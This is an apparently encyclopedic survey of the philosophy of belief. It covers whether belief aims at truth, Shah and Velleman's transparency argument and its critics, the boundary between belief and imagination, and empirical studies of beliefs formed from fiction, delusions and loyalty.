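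What counts as failure also changes, because an organ fails when it doesn't do what selection favoured it for doing. If selection favoured a system that detects predators too readily, because fleeing needlessly does less harm than fleeing too late, then a person who mistakes a bush for a lion has a false belief from a system that is working as it should. Velleman can say that truth-seeking mechanisms also regulate this belief, but he must also explain why their function, rather than that of the predator-detecting system, determines whether the belief is correct.

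In *Belief and Aims* (2012), McHugh suggests a middle position by noting that regulation can be automatic without being subpersonal. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking, but she is still the one aiming to drive smoothly. If believing were like this, the aim would belong to the believer. But the driver's other aims can override her habits. For example, she will change gear more roughly if she is late for a train. Owens could therefore ask again why the aim of winning a prize doesn't override the regulation of belief in the same way.

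Steglich-Petersen goes further and gives up the literal aim for automatic beliefs. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia, he says that only someone who intends to get a matter right has a belief in the primary sense. Other states count as beliefs because they help, to some degree, to achieve the aim that such a person would have. This keeps the ordinary meaning of "aim", but it makes most beliefs secondary cases. But the woman in the attic seems to believe that it is raining just as fully as the woman who studied the forecast for her picnic.

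"Function" would therefore be a more accurate word than "aim" for what the system has. The metaphor of an aim still has content, since biologists explain organs by their functions, but it becomes misleading when an argument moves from the system's function to what the believer has reason to do. That step requires the believer to have the end herself. Velleman came to think that the mechanism could not explain everything. In his later paper with Shah, he kept it for beliefs that people form without reflection and used a norm to explain why only evidence counts when they consciously ask themselves what to believe.

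## The view that belief answers to a norm of truth

The woman planning a picnic hears from a neighbour that it will rain on Saturday, and she wonders whether to believe him. Philosophers call conscious reasoning about whether to believe something doxastic deliberation. She will hardly think about belief itself as she considers the clouds, the forecast and how often the neighbour has been wrong. Once she concludes that it will rain, she has no further decision to make about whether to believe it. In *How Truth Governs Belief*, Shah (2003) argued that the best explanation of this familiar fact is that belief answers to a norm of truth. Velleman, who had tried to explain belief by its aim, or by the mechanisms that regulate it, changed his mind because of Shah's argument.

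### From whether to believe something to whether it is true

Someone deciding whether to believe that it will rain turns at once to whether it will rain, because answering the second question also answers the first. Shah calls this transparency. Deciding whether to suppose or imagine that it will rain doesn't work this way, because whether it will rain doesn't settle whether to suppose or imagine it.

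On Shah's view, the woman does not infer what to believe from what is true. That inference would need an extra premise, such as that it is good to believe the truth about Saturday's weather, and she could reject that premise. Shah thinks anyone who deliberates about belief must reason as she does. *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), a seminar handout on his work, quotes him as denying that transparency is just a "quirky feature of human psychology".

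Transparency allows for bad reasoning. The woman's wish for a dry Saturday may lead her to dismiss the forecast, as long as she doesn't knowingly count the wish as a reason for believing it will be dry. Transparency also allows people to manage their own beliefs. Pascal's Wager is an argument that believing in God is in a person's interest, even if she has no evidence that God exists. Shah and Velleman point out that accepting the argument doesn't make anyone believe in God. It only gives a person a reason to do things that might bring the belief about.

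Philosophers also use "transparency" for a point about self-knowledge that Gareth Evans made in 1982. In a passage quoted in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, Evans observes that to say whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he has to consider the same facts about the world as he would to say whether there will be one. Evans was describing how people find out what they *do* believe, whereas Shah describes how they settle what *to* believe. García Rodríguez (2019), in *Expression and the transparency of belief*, notes that "Do you believe it?" can ask either whether someone does believe something or whether to believe it.

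The question of what to believe and the question of what one already believes can have different answers. Shah and Velleman describe someone who reasons that his plane is not going to crash but finds that, because of a phobia, he still believes it will. If the woman wants to know what she thought about Saturday before the neighbour spoke, she should notice her first reaction and avoid weighing the evidence, because weighing it could change her mind.

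### The argument for the norm

Shah argued that Velleman's original account couldn't explain transparency, and two years later he and Velleman defended an alternative.

1. When people deliberate about whether to believe something, they treat only considerations about its truth as relevant.
2. Suppose that belief is just acceptance regulated for truth. The regulation could be strong, so that only truth-tracking processes affect what a person accepts, or weak, so that wishes and other influences can also affect it.
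3. Strong regulation would rule out beliefs that come from wishful thinking. The bride would not count as believing that her wedding day will be dry, but she plainly does believe it.
4. Weak regulation leaves room for the bride but does not explain transparency. If an attitude can be a belief even though its benefits helped to produce it, someone deliberating about what to believe has no reason to ignore the benefits.
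5. Suppose instead that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to believe something uses the concept, and so applies the standard to the belief she is considering. She therefore has to find out whether the proposition is true.
6. People apply the standard only when they use the concept, and they can form beliefs without using it. Wishes can therefore influence beliefs, even though nobody who is deliberating can treat a wish as a reason.
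7. The standard of correctness explains both transparency and wishful thinking, and regulation alone does not. So the concept of belief includes the standard.

Shah calls the problem in steps 2 to 4 the "teleologist's dilemma", after philosophers who explain belief by an aim or function. The handout considers three responses. First, Velleman could accept strong regulation and say that wishful beliefs come from a system that is not working as designed. But it is unlikely that every such belief is a malfunction, since evolution may have favoured some of these errors. Second, he could say that people who deliberate intend to accept only what is true, and that this intention explains transparency. According to the handout, it is doubtful that such an intention regulates the verdict every time anyone deliberates. Third, he could say that regulation is strong during deliberation and weak otherwise.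 The handout argues that this is poorly motivated, and that wishes can influence people even while they deliberate, provided that they don't notice.

That last observation also counts against strong regulation. The woman could be wrong about what is moving her, so a mechanism that responded only to evidence would not by itself explain why she *takes* the evidence to be all that matters. According to the handout, Shah himself concluded that even strong regulation would leave transparency unexplained.

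Nobody can believe something just by deciding to, which raises the question of how anyone can deliberate about what to believe. Shah and Velleman answer by distinguishing belief, which is a lasting state, from judgement, which is a mental act of affirming a proposition. A person can affirm any proposition in her head, but she makes a judgement only if she is trying to get the answer right. Otherwise she is telling herself a story or making a conjecture. Judgements usually produce beliefs, so she can deliberate about what to believe by reasoning towards a judgement. Because judgement is an act, Shah and Velleman accept that it literally aims at truth. Their account of deliberation therefore keeps Velleman's original idea of an aim, and critics can ask whether that aim would explain transparency without the norm.

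Shah and Velleman also explain why the standard for belief is truth rather than, say, good method. Mathematicians rely on proofs, doctors rely on tests, and people who expect the sun to rise rely on past experience. These methods have little in common except that people think they lead to the truth. If the standard were only to follow such methods, belief would be several attitudes instead of one.

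### How much regulation belief still requires

Shah and Velleman kept regulation alongside the norm. In their joint account, an acceptance can count as a belief only if it is in fact regulated for truth "to some extent". They require this weak regulation because they think it would be wrong to hold someone to a standard she has no disposition to meet.

They don't say how weak the regulation can be. Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, suggests a rough limit. If an attitude survived sufficiently obvious evidence that it was false, we would find it hard to call it a belief. So the bride can ignore every forecast and still believe that the day will be dry, but if she remained certain while standing in a downpour, we might wonder whether her certainty was a belief. Some beliefs may not be regulated by truth even weakly. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti,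 in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, press this objection using beliefs that people pick up from fiction.

Toddlers and animals can satisfy the requirement without having any concept of belief. Shah and Velleman call them unwitting believers. A dog can stop expecting food when it sees an empty bowl, although it has never thought of its expectation as correct or incorrect. Whether the dog has a belief depends only on what it accepts and how that acceptance is regulated. A person who calls the dog's state a belief applies the norm to it, and so treats it as correct or incorrect.

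This reflects Shah and Velleman's expressivism, the view that calling an attitude correct is accepting a norm for it, not describing a further property it has. Shah later gave up expressivism, according to the handout, but in the joint paper it implies that the facts can leave open whether an attitude is a belief. Shah and Velleman imagine a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. This view has survived some opportunities for refutation, but it may be only a useful fantasy that spurs him to work. They think that no fact settles whether it is a belief or a fantasy, and that he has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth.

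People make similar decisions about hypotheses. Someone who adds up a column of figures and gets 1,234 can treat the total as a hypothesis while she checks it, or stop checking and believe it. Shah and Velleman allow practical considerations to count in this decision. A person may have good reason to believe, and not merely suspect, that a predator is in the shadows, because further testing could be fatal. Someone who seems to have proved a famous mathematical conjecture should probably continue only to suspect that the proof works.

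They use this distinction to answer apparent counterexamples to transparency. Whenever someone seems to believe for practical reasons, they say, she is really choosing how to classify something she already accepts. This fits the predator and the column of figures well. But it also makes transparency harder to refute, because Shah and Velleman can always redescribe a practical reason for belief as a reason for classifying an acceptance. They would need an independent way to tell the two kinds of reason apart in difficult cases.

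### Whether a permission can explain transparency

Shah and Velleman understand "correct" as a kind of permission. Their norm forbids false beliefs but doesn't require anyone to believe every truth. Such a requirement would be absurd. In an example from *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief* (Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof, 2019), everyone would have to believe thousands of truths about how many blades of grass grow on each private lawn in London.

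Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof argue that a permission is too weak for step 5. When the woman concludes that it will rain on Saturday, the norm only permits her to believe it. She could apparently still ask whether the belief would spoil her week, and decline to form it. But transparency was supposed to leave her no further question to ask. The handout raises a similar difficulty using chess, where knowing that a move is legal doesn't settle whether to make it.

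The difficulty is clearer when the truth is unwelcome. In *Explaining Doxastic Transparency*, Sullivan-Bissett (2017) imagines that, while trying to finish a paper, she has strong evidence that her partner is unfaithful. She would much rather not believe it until the paper is done. If the norm only permitted the belief, she could judge that he was unfaithful and put off believing it, but she can't.

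Shah and Velleman answer that someone who deliberates is already committed to forming the belief if it would be correct, and that this commitment turns the permission into something like a requirement. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reply that the commitment then explains what the norm was meant to explain. They also deny that deliberation has to end in belief or disbelief. In an example they borrow from Jane Friedman, someone withholds belief about Middle Eastern politics because he feels it would be morally corrupt to have any opinion on the subject. A norm that merely permits true beliefs doesn't forbid withholding belief in this way.

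A defender of the norm can reply that transparency involves two shifts, one between questions and one between answers. The first, from asking whether to believe that it will rain to asking whether it will, needs explaining because these are different questions. The norm can explain it, since whether the woman may believe that it will rain depends on whether it will. The second, from concluding that it will rain to believing that it will, needs no explanation if drawing the conclusion already *is* believing it. The weakness of the permission then wouldn't matter here, since there would be nothing for it to explain.

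This reply deals with most ordinary cases, including the unfaithful partner. It fits less well with Shah and Velleman's own account, in which a nervous passenger can judge that the plane is safe without believing it. A defender could say that the passenger hasn't settled the question, but would then give up the distinction between judgement and belief that Shah and Velleman use to explain how deliberation is possible.

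It also isn't clear that a permission explains all of the first shift. It explains why the woman has to ask whether it will rain, but not why she can't also ask whether she would be happier without the belief. Shah and Velleman assume that nobody can genuinely apply the norm of truth to an attitude while trying only to make it meet some competing standard. But they allow people to follow additional, compatible norms, such as speed or caution. A policy of not believing unpleasant truths is compatible with a norm that forbids only false beliefs. So the norm better explains why people consider truth when deliberating than why they consider nothing else.

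Glüer and Wikforss raise another problem for the norm, which is that a person can't use it to decide what to believe. They argue that she would first have to know whether the proposition was true, and by then she would already believe it. Shah and Velleman accept that nobody can aim at truth directly. On their view, the woman follows the norm by using methods she thinks lead to the truth, such as reading the forecast. This is a reasonable answer, but it means she needs some beliefs about which methods are reliable before she can deliberate about any others, so her first beliefs must have formed in some other way.

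### Explanations that do without the norm

Steglich-Petersen first answered the dilemma by arguing that regulation can be weak in general and strict in deliberation. Wishes may affect many of the woman's beliefs, but when she asks herself what to believe, she adopts the aim of getting the answer right, and only evidence can help her do that. Shah and Velleman already accept that judgement has this aim, so it is fair to ask what the norm adds. Sullivan-Bissett, following Owens, replies that people can weigh any genuine aim against their other aims. If an aim explained transparency, the woman could decide that finishing her paper mattered more than believing the truth about her partner.

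Steglich-Petersen later came to think that he and Shah had been wrong to assume that the concept of *belief* forces people to consider only the truth when deciding what to believe. Philosophers who understand the concept disagree about whether truth is all that matters in that decision, so merely understanding it is unlikely to have this effect.

Steglich-Petersen also thinks that Shah's description of transparency is too strong. A person can ask herself whether believing in an afterlife would make her happier, and even conclude that believing in it would be a good idea on the whole. But she can't form the belief directly on that basis. He therefore restates transparency as a limit on how deliberation can lead to belief. Deliberation can lead directly to a belief only through considerations that the person *takes* to bear on its truth. She may be badly wrong about which considerations do,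 as when someone takes a cross burnt into a slice of toast as evidence that God exists.

The same limit applies when someone asks whether a proposition is true without thinking about belief. Steglich-Petersen explains this by the general principle that nobody can do something with a certain aim while aware that it won't further that aim. If a man said that he rolled over in bed twice every morning to improve his health, and that he knew it made no difference, we would doubt one of the two claims. In the same way, someone who asked whether it was raining and knowingly let a prize determine their answer would not be trying to find out.

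To extend the explanation to belief, he argues that people who ask what to believe are often just asking what is true. In his first example, Bob reads one forecast of sun on the Costa Brava and another of cloud, and says, "Now I wonder what to believe!" Bob is wondering about the weather. In the second, Bob dreads death and asks whether he should adopt a belief in an afterlife despite the lack of evidence. Here Bob is asking about belief, and his question doesn't immediately become the question whether there is an afterlife.

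The forecast example is convincing, and so is the contrast between the two examples. In the second, though, Bob can't make himself believe in an afterlife just by concluding that the belief would comfort him, and the aim of finding out the truth doesn't explain why, because he isn't asking what the truth is. Shah and Velleman would say that he couldn't think of an attitude adopted for comfort as a belief. Steglich-Petersen has shown that much everyday deliberation doesn't need this explanation, but Bob's inability may still need it.

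McHugh goes further and doubts that deliberation is always transparent, even in the restricted sense. As Sullivan-Bissett reports, he first points out that practical considerations can occur to people while they deliberate, so transparency must be the claim that such considerations cannot move them. He then rejects that claim too, citing cases such as a person whose reason for withholding belief in a friend's guilt is their friendship. Sullivan-Bissett answers that the friendship only raises the standard of proof, which preserves transparency for *forming* beliefs. McHugh's doubt is stronger for withholding belief, where Friedman's example also suggests that reasons other than evidence can play a part.

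Sullivan-Bissett accepts transparency and explains it by biology. She thinks that explaining it by an aim or by a norm fails because either would make transparency something believers do, by pursuing a goal or following a rule. If it were, they could sometimes stop. But people find that they can't deliberate in any other way, and she takes this passivity as a sign that something below the level of their intentions is responsible.

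Her account starts from a version of the motivational view, so truth is not part of what belief is. She then adds that, in humans, natural selection favoured mechanisms that produce true beliefs, because true beliefs tend to make actions succeed. She compares these mechanisms to the one that changes a chameleon's colour, whose function is to produce whatever pattern matches the animal's surroundings. Belief-forming mechanisms have the function of producing beliefs that match the world, and in deliberation they do this by making people attend only to how things seem to be. The woman planning a picnic can deliberate this way without knowing that true beliefs are useful, just as a chameleon can change colour without knowing about camouflage.

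On this account, transparency is contingent. Creatures with a different history could have beliefs and deliberate about them without it. Shah would object that deliberation without transparency would not be about *belief*, but Sullivan-Bissett suspects that the only reason philosophers think transparency is necessary is that they have tried to explain it by the nature of belief. Since neither the aim nor the norm explains transparency well, she sees no reason to keep treating it as necessary.

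Sullivan-Bissett's biological account makes it unsurprising that people care about truth when they deliberate, but it has more trouble explaining why they can't openly consider anything else. She allows that the mechanisms that produce beliefs have a second function, which is to produce beliefs that are useful to the believer whether or not they are true. If selection sometimes favoured such beliefs, it could have let people count usefulness as a reason when they deliberate, at least occasionally. Sullivan-Bissett says that the second function operates only when accurate beliefs would stop the believer from functioning well. But someone deliberating about whether her partner is faithful may be in that situation, and she still can't treat her peace of mind as a reason to believe that he is.

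### Belief as a commitment to the truth

In *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, Singh tries to combine the psychological side of Velleman's earlier view with the norm of truth. Shah and Velleman put the standard of correctness in the concept of belief. Singh asks what about belief itself makes the standard apply, and answers that believers impose it. On his view, to believe that it will rain is to represent it as true that it will rain, and in doing so to make that representation subject to the standard of being correct if and only if it will rain.

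He compares this to a commitment between people. When Jacky commits herself to Joan, she gives herself reasons to treat Joan in certain ways, and Joan can complain if she doesn't. Someone who commits herself to the truth of a proposition can likewise be criticized if it is false. The commitment is exclusive, like a monogamous relationship, so she can't also count her representation as correct because it is useful. People have no infallible access to the truth, so they can keep the commitment only by following the evidence. They are therefore committed to following the evidence too, just as Jacky can't commit herself to Joan without committing herself to what that involves.

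Singh uses the commitment to separate belief from other forms of acceptance. A lawyer who assumes in court that his client is innocent doesn't violate any standard he has set himself if the client is guilty. If the man in the cellar holds his supposition to any standard, it is that of being useful in his argument. Someone who lets her imagination wander makes no commitment at all.

The account also offers a way out of the dilemma. The bride has committed herself to the truth of her belief that the day will be dry, and her wishful thinking fails that commitment. She still has the belief, much as a neglectful friend is still a friend. But if she *knowingly* accepted that it would be dry on grounds she took to be unrelated to the weather, she would not have made the commitment, and her attitude would not be a belief. This explains more directly than a permission does why deliberation excludes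 practical reasons. The account does not let people believe at will, though Singh says belief involves the will. He points out that sincere assertion is also voluntary, yet nobody can sincerely assert something without taking it to be true.

Shah and Velleman had already objected to explaining belief as commitment. If committing oneself to the truth of a proposition is a mental act, they say, it sounds like judgement rather than belief. If it is accepting a norm, then toddlers and animals can't believe anything, because they lack the concepts needed to accept one. Singh's account seems open to both objections, since he describes the commitment as an exercise of the power to impose a standard on oneself. He concedes that his account applies most plausibly to explicit beliefs that a person has at some point asserted, aloud or in her head.

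He suggests extending it to tacit beliefs that follow easily from explicit ones, such as a person's belief that she is less than 143 inches tall. But the woman in the attic believed it was raining because she heard the drumming, without deriving that belief from anything she had already asserted. Velleman's mechanism explains her belief more easily than Singh's commitment does, though the commitment better explains the case of the woman who stops to ask whether her neighbour is right.

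Singh's account also leaves open whether delusions are beliefs. On his view, a delusion is a belief if the person has committed herself to its truth, even if no evidence will change her mind. A stubborn representation that conflicts with what she has committed herself to is not a belief.

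## The view that no sharp line separates belief from imagination

Most of the accounts so far treat belief and imagination as two different attitudes and look for what separates them. Some philosophers doubt that a sharp line does. They point to attitudes that seem to lie between the two, such as a child's thoughts when she is absorbed in a game of pretend, or a delusion that a patient sincerely asserts no matter what anyone tells him. Such attitudes also test the claim that evidence regulates belief, since people often call them beliefs even though they resist evidence.

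### States between belief and imagination

Sinhababu, in *Imagination and Belief*, sets out two arguments for intermediate states and rejects both. The first comes from Susanna Schellenberg. In her example, two friends fighting a make-believe duel with sticks are so absorbed that they don't stop to think that touching a friend with a stick counts as killing a rival in the game. The thought that a blow would kill the rival leads a player to strike immediately, as a belief would. Schellenberg concludes that this thought has become partly belief-like. On her view, pure imaginings lie at one end of a continuum and pure beliefs at the other, and players can move smoothly along it.

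Sam Liao and Tyler Doggett reply with the case of a mother whose daughter drags her into a game of cops and robbers, and who becomes completely absorbed in it. If her thought that she is a cop were even partly a belief, she should be somewhat inclined to call the police department and ask why it hasn't paid her, but she isn't. Sinhababu suggests that she vividly imagines her daughter as a robber, much as if she were seeing one, and that this gives her ordinary beliefs about what is happening *in the game*. Seeing food on a plate leads just as smoothly to believing that there is food there, and nobody concludes from this that there is a state halfway between seeing and believing.

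The missing pay is a good objection to a single scale, on which a state would gain all of belief's effects together, but a weaker one to a state that has some of those effects without the others. Andy Egan thinks delusions are states of this second kind. In Capgras delusion, patients insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One 59-year-old man, Fred, told his wife, Wilma, that she was not Wilma and that the real Wilma had probably gone out and would be back later. Such patients mean what they say, and some have attacked the supposed impostor. But strong contrary evidence doesn't change their minds, and the delusion affects the rest of their thinking and behaviour less than one would expect of a belief. Egan therefore proposes that a delusion combines part of the role of belief with part of the role of imagination.

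Sinhababu prefers an explanation from psychology. Seeing a familiar face normally brings a feeling of familiarity, which raises the conductance of the skin. Patients with Capgras delusion can name the face but don't show this response. People with prosopagnosia, who can't tell whose face they are looking at, have the opposite problem. In one experiment, they correctly picked which of two faces they had seen before only 53% of the time, but they preferred the one they had seen 70% of the time. If Wilma's face feels like a stranger's, Fred may simply form a false belief to fit a strange experience. The belief has narrow effects because the experience has little bearing on anything else. Someone who woke up with skin that looked blue would probably believe that it was blue, try to wash it off, and otherwise carry on as before.

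This explains how the delusion starts and why it stays so isolated, but less well why Fred keeps it after his wife has corrected him. A man whose skin looked blue to him would presumably believe everyone else if they told him it wasn't.

### Several differences instead of a norm

Sinhababu himself thinks that belief and imagination differ in kind, by several features at once. *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination* (Sinhababu, 2013) lists four: beliefs combine with one another in inference, follow perception, combine with desires to motivate action, and determine what people sincerely assert.

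Imaginings also combine with one another in inference, but not freely with beliefs. A man might imagine that his house is on fire and that he is an indestructible superhero, while believing that fire can hurt him. The imagined fire and this belief together imply that he is in danger, but he doesn't draw that conclusion, because he imagines one premise and believes the other. Belief and imagination differ more sharply in how they relate to perception. Someone reading *Macbeth* sees a page of print, believes that she is holding a book, and imagines three witches.

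Imagination also has its own features. People can usually imagine something just by deciding to, and what they imagine often resembles what they perceive. In 1910 the psychologist C. W. Perky asked people to imagine objects on a blank screen while a projector slowly brought up faint pictures of the same objects. People who were imagining a banana mistook the projected banana for their own mental image.

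On this account, responding to evidence is one mark of belief among several, and distinguishing belief from imagination does not require a norm of truth. Shah and Velleman use the norm to settle unclear cases, such as whether a philosopher who sees a colleague as an adversary believes it or is entertaining a useful fantasy.

Sinhababu objects that applying a norm to an attitude doesn't turn it into a different attitude. Suppose a man thinks it unjust to imagine that someone loves him when she doesn't, and so holds his imaginings to a norm of truth. If he then fantasises that a woman loves him, though he believes she doesn't, he breaks his own rule but doesn't come to believe that she loves him. Vera resolves never even to assume anything false, but then assumes a position she rejects while trying to refute it. She still doesn't believe it. Conversely, Priscilla, a thorough pragmatist, thinks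 that people should judge all their representations by usefulness and never by truth. She has dropped the norm but still has beliefs.

Shah and Velleman can answer part of this. They also require that a belief actually be regulated for truth, so the runaway fantasy would not count as one. Since they allow toddlers and dogs to have beliefs without accepting any norm, they could say that Priscilla has beliefs as long as the people describing her apply the norm to her. But Sinhababu points out that they also tell observers to defer to a person about what she believes. Without that deference, whether Priscilla believed something would often depend on other people's norms instead of evidence about her, which would be a strange way to attribute beliefs. His objection also seems right about the unclear case, since the philosopher might resolve to hold his view of his colleague to the truth and go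 on fantasising anyway.

Sinhababu's list doesn't settle the unclear cases either. He doesn't say how many of the features a belief needs, or what to conclude when they conflict. For example, the philosopher might sincerely call his colleague an adversary but take no steps to protect himself. The list separates typical beliefs from typical imaginings, but it doesn't rule out attitudes that have only some of the features, as Egan proposed. To reject these intermediate states, Sinhababu has to explain each apparent example in another way, as he does with Capgras delusion.

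### What readers take from stories

Stories raise a different difficulty for the thesis that belief aims at truth, because people seem to form ordinary beliefs from them without regard to evidence. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti use several experiments to argue for this objection.

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read about a young girl who goes shopping with her sister and is stabbed to death by an escaped psychiatric patient. They told some readers it was a short story and others it was a newspaper report. Readers then rated their absorption on fifteen seven-point items and said how far they agreed with claims the story suggested, such as that malls are not safe. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with these claims. The label made no difference to how much readers agreed, even among those who remembered it correctly.

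People who already held these opinions might have found the story more absorbing. To check this, Green and Brock asked fifty people for their opinions five to nine weeks before they read the story, and those opinions did not significantly predict absorption. This doesn't prove that absorption changed anyone's mind, because some other trait, such as being easily swayed, could explain both the absorption and the agreement. In a later study Green tried to vary absorption by giving readers different instructions, but the instructions didn't affect how absorbed they said they were. The finding about the label doesn't depend on whether absorption changes minds.

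Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) had participants read four stories, each of which mentioned eight facts, half correctly and half incorrectly. For example, a character called the instrument for navigating by the stars a sextant in one version of a story and a compass in another. Participants then took a general knowledge test of 96 questions and were told not to guess. Some were warned, either before the stories or before the test, that fiction writers take liberties with facts and that some of the information might be wrong. Warned readers made fewer mistakes overall, but they gave the wrong answers from the stories as often as unwarned readers did.

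These results bear on Steglich-Petersen's answer to the dilemma about how strong truth-regulation has to be. He argues that even careful deliberation is only weakly regulated, because people are biased and their attention lapses, and that all beliefs share this weak regulation. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti reply that beliefs from fiction are regulated even less. The readers know the story is made up, so it gives them no new evidence about malls. If Steglich-Petersen lowers the standard far enough to include their beliefs, he will find it harder to explain transparency.

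One response is to deny that the readers have beliefs at all. Anna Ichino and Gregory Currie point out that in other experiments of this kind, people returned to their earlier opinions within days or even hours. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti answer that a belief can be short-lived, since people sometimes form one and drop it in the same conversation. Steglich-Petersen thinks the return to earlier opinions supports his view, because it suggests that truth regulates these beliefs after they have formed.

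Alternatively, readers may treat a story as the author's testimony. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti object that a belief based on such testimony would not be justified after a warning that some details may be wrong. But a belief can respond to an indication of truth without being justified. Novelists get many background facts right, and readers can't tell from that warning whether the detail about the compass is wrong.

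The experiments also tested how these beliefs form, not how well they survive correction. As Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti describe the experiments, the experimenters did not tell readers that the instrument was a sextant and then ask them again. The results count heavily against the claim that evidence controls how every belief begins, but they leave open whether evidence could remove the beliefs later.

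### Delusion, faith and loyalty

Delusions and religious convictions resist evidence. Flores (2021) observes in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* that patients often respond to direct evidence against a delusion with strange explanations that are obviously made up. Some philosophers take delusions to be beliefs and conclude that belief doesn't have to respond to evidence. Others conclude that delusions are not beliefs. A similar dispute arises over religious convictions. Van Leeuwen argues that many of them are a separate attitude, which he calls religious credence, while others, such as Neil Levy, think they are ordinary factual beliefs.

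Everyday language gives Van Leeuwen some support. Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues described two women who refuse aspirin. Kerry refuses it because it has never worked for her, and Terry because her church teaches that prayer, not medicine, cures illness. When people completed sentences about cases like these, they chose "thinks" 62% of the time when the reason was practical and "believes" 74% of the time when it was religious.

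Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, looked for the same distinction outside religion in three online studies with more than 1,800 American adults. In the first study, participants read stories about people's beliefs. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity, but believes that John didn't. In one version, Adam cares about the truth and would accept strong evidence of John's guilt. In the other, he cares about being a loyal friend and would have trouble accepting John's guilt whatever the evidence. Other stories used faith, moral commitment or identity in place of loyalty.

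Participants described the two kinds of case differently. When the belief served loyalty or a similar value, their odds of choosing "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high, and their odds of saying the character "decided to believe" it rather than "decided whether to believe" it were about 2.7 times as high. Their odds of describing the belief as all-or-nothing rather than as a probability were about 1.7 times as high. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for how certain the character seemed.

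The second study tested the reverse inference. Two people agree, for instance, that there is alien life on Earth, but one says "I think" and the other says "I believe". Participants expected the one who said "I think" to be more willing to change her mind and more interested in accuracy. In the third study, participants judged which person was more likely to take certain actions. An anonymous gift of $1,000 to research on alien threats is useful only if there are aliens, whereas becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts can show someone's loyalties even if there are none. Participants linked the gift to the person who said "I think" more closely than they linked the public role to her, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But they thought the person who said "I believe" was more likely to do either, probably because she sounded more certain.

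The studies are about how people describe and predict one another, so they are only indirect evidence about belief itself. In the second study, the researchers told participants that one of the two people would follow the evidence and the other would not. People who can match this contrast to a choice of words may not draw it unprompted. Vesga and colleagues leave open whether there are two kinds of belief or two ends of a continuum. They think a space with several dimensions may fit better, because the three ways of describing a belief were only modestly correlated.

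They also consider the idea that Adam has an ordinary belief and that loyalty merely interferes with its response to evidence. They doubt this, because many people in earlier experiments treated loyalty as a legitimate reason for a belief, not a distortion. But whether people approve of Adam's loyalty is a separate question from what would happen to his belief if he stopped caring about John.

### A capacity that other things can mask

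Several defenders of the link between belief and evidence build on this idea of interference. They require only that a believer be *able* to respond to evidence. Helton (2020) holds, in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, that a person who believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it can revise the belief using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. She may not be much inclined to revise it, and the revision need not be voluntary.

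Helton argues for this in three steps:

1. Someone with strong evidence against one of her beliefs has a rational obligation to revise it, though other obligations may outweigh this one.
2. If someone has a rational obligation to revise a mental state, she can revise it with her present mechanisms and skills.
3. So anyone with strong evidence against one of her beliefs can revise it.

To support the second step, Helton points out that someone who can't read Mandarin has no rational obligation to correct a belief because of what a Mandarin text says. Emotions and other mental states don't remove an obligation in the same way. Someone may be too fond of a friend to accept that she is a thief, but if he would accept it without the fondness, he is able to accept it and ought to. By this standard, Adam can believe that John is innocent.

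Helton's requirement covers how beliefs are revised but not how they form, because some evidence suggests that people believe by default any idea they entertain, and a requirement on formation might then imply that they have no beliefs. So a reader who picks up from a story the false idea that sailors navigate by the stars with a compass believes it if she could correct it after checking a reference book.

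Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, defends a similar requirement but rejects Helton's first step, because animals have beliefs and it is doubtful that they have obligations. Flores argues instead that people need the concept of belief partly to pick out attitudes that they can change by offering one another evidence. Calling a conviction a belief indicates that reasoning with the person could work, though it may be slow and difficult. Distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep the belief can stop someone from responding to evidence without removing the capacity to do so, much as padding can keep a glass from breaking though the glass is still fragile.

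There is some evidence that people with delusions have this capacity. Flores notes that patients work hard to avoid evidence against their delusions, which would be puzzling if such evidence couldn't affect them. Many also give up a delusion during cognitive behavioural therapy, in which they go through the evidence with a therapist. The success of therapy is better support, since people may avoid evidence merely because it upsets them. But therapy doesn't help everyone, and some patients' recovery doesn't show that the others have the same capacity. The idea of a mask does help explain Fred's case, because each time he sees Wilma, the missing feeling of familiarity gives him new apparent evidence that she is an impostor.

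This version still distinguishes imagination from belief. A teacher marking essays in her flat while imagining a tropical holiday can see where she is. Nothing masks her response to that evidence, and her beliefs fit it, but she goes on imagining the beach. Flores also considers people who decide to imagine only what is true. Their imaginings follow the evidence only as long as they want them to, whereas the capacity that belief requires doesn't depend on such a decision.

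The main danger is that a defender could explain any failure to respond to evidence by supposing a mask. The claim can be tested only if we can independently identify the mask and see what happens when it is weaker. This is partly possible for delusions. Flores expects religious faith to work the same way, but therapy for delusions is not evidence about faith.

The requirement also excludes some states that look much like beliefs. Helton imagines Sheryl, who learns from excellent evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to give up this view, though her mind is otherwise intact. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers and her friends tell her repeatedly, but she still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. Helton concludes that Sheryl doesn't believe the market is on Fridays, and Flores's requirement implies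 the same.

To make this easier to accept, Helton describes Carolyn, the heroine of the novel *Uncle Vampire*. Carolyn sincerely says that her uncle is a vampire, and she acts on this idea and reasons from it, but it is a fantasy that helps her cope with his sexual abuse. If the fantasy is not a belief, then sincere assertion, action and inference are not enough for belief. But Carolyn also believes the truth about her uncle, whereas Sheryl has no other opinion about the market. Sheryl believed the same view the day before the lesion, so it is hard to accept that she is now only supposing or pretending.

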